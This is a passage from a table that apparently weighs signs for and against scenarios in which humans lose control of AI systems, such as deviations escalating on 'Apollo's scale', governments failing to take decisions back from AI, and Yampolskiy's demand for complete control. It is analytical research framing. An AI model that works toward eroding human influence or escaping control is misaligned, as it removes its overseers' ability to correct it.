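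| Lost by degrees, on Apollo's scale | A growing share of deviations become bounded losses, and these become harder to contain | Fewer deviations escalate, even as AI systems do more critical work | Companies report more deviations after reporting becomes compulsory |
| Lost as human influence erodes | Governments try to take important decisions back from AI systems and fail | They take such decisions back and can live with the results | Companies delegate more routine tasks |
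| Kept only if it is complete, as Yampolskiy requires | The chance of an irreversible mistake grows as systems become more capable | That chance falls faster than the number of decisions rises | Another proof that nobody can control a system completely |
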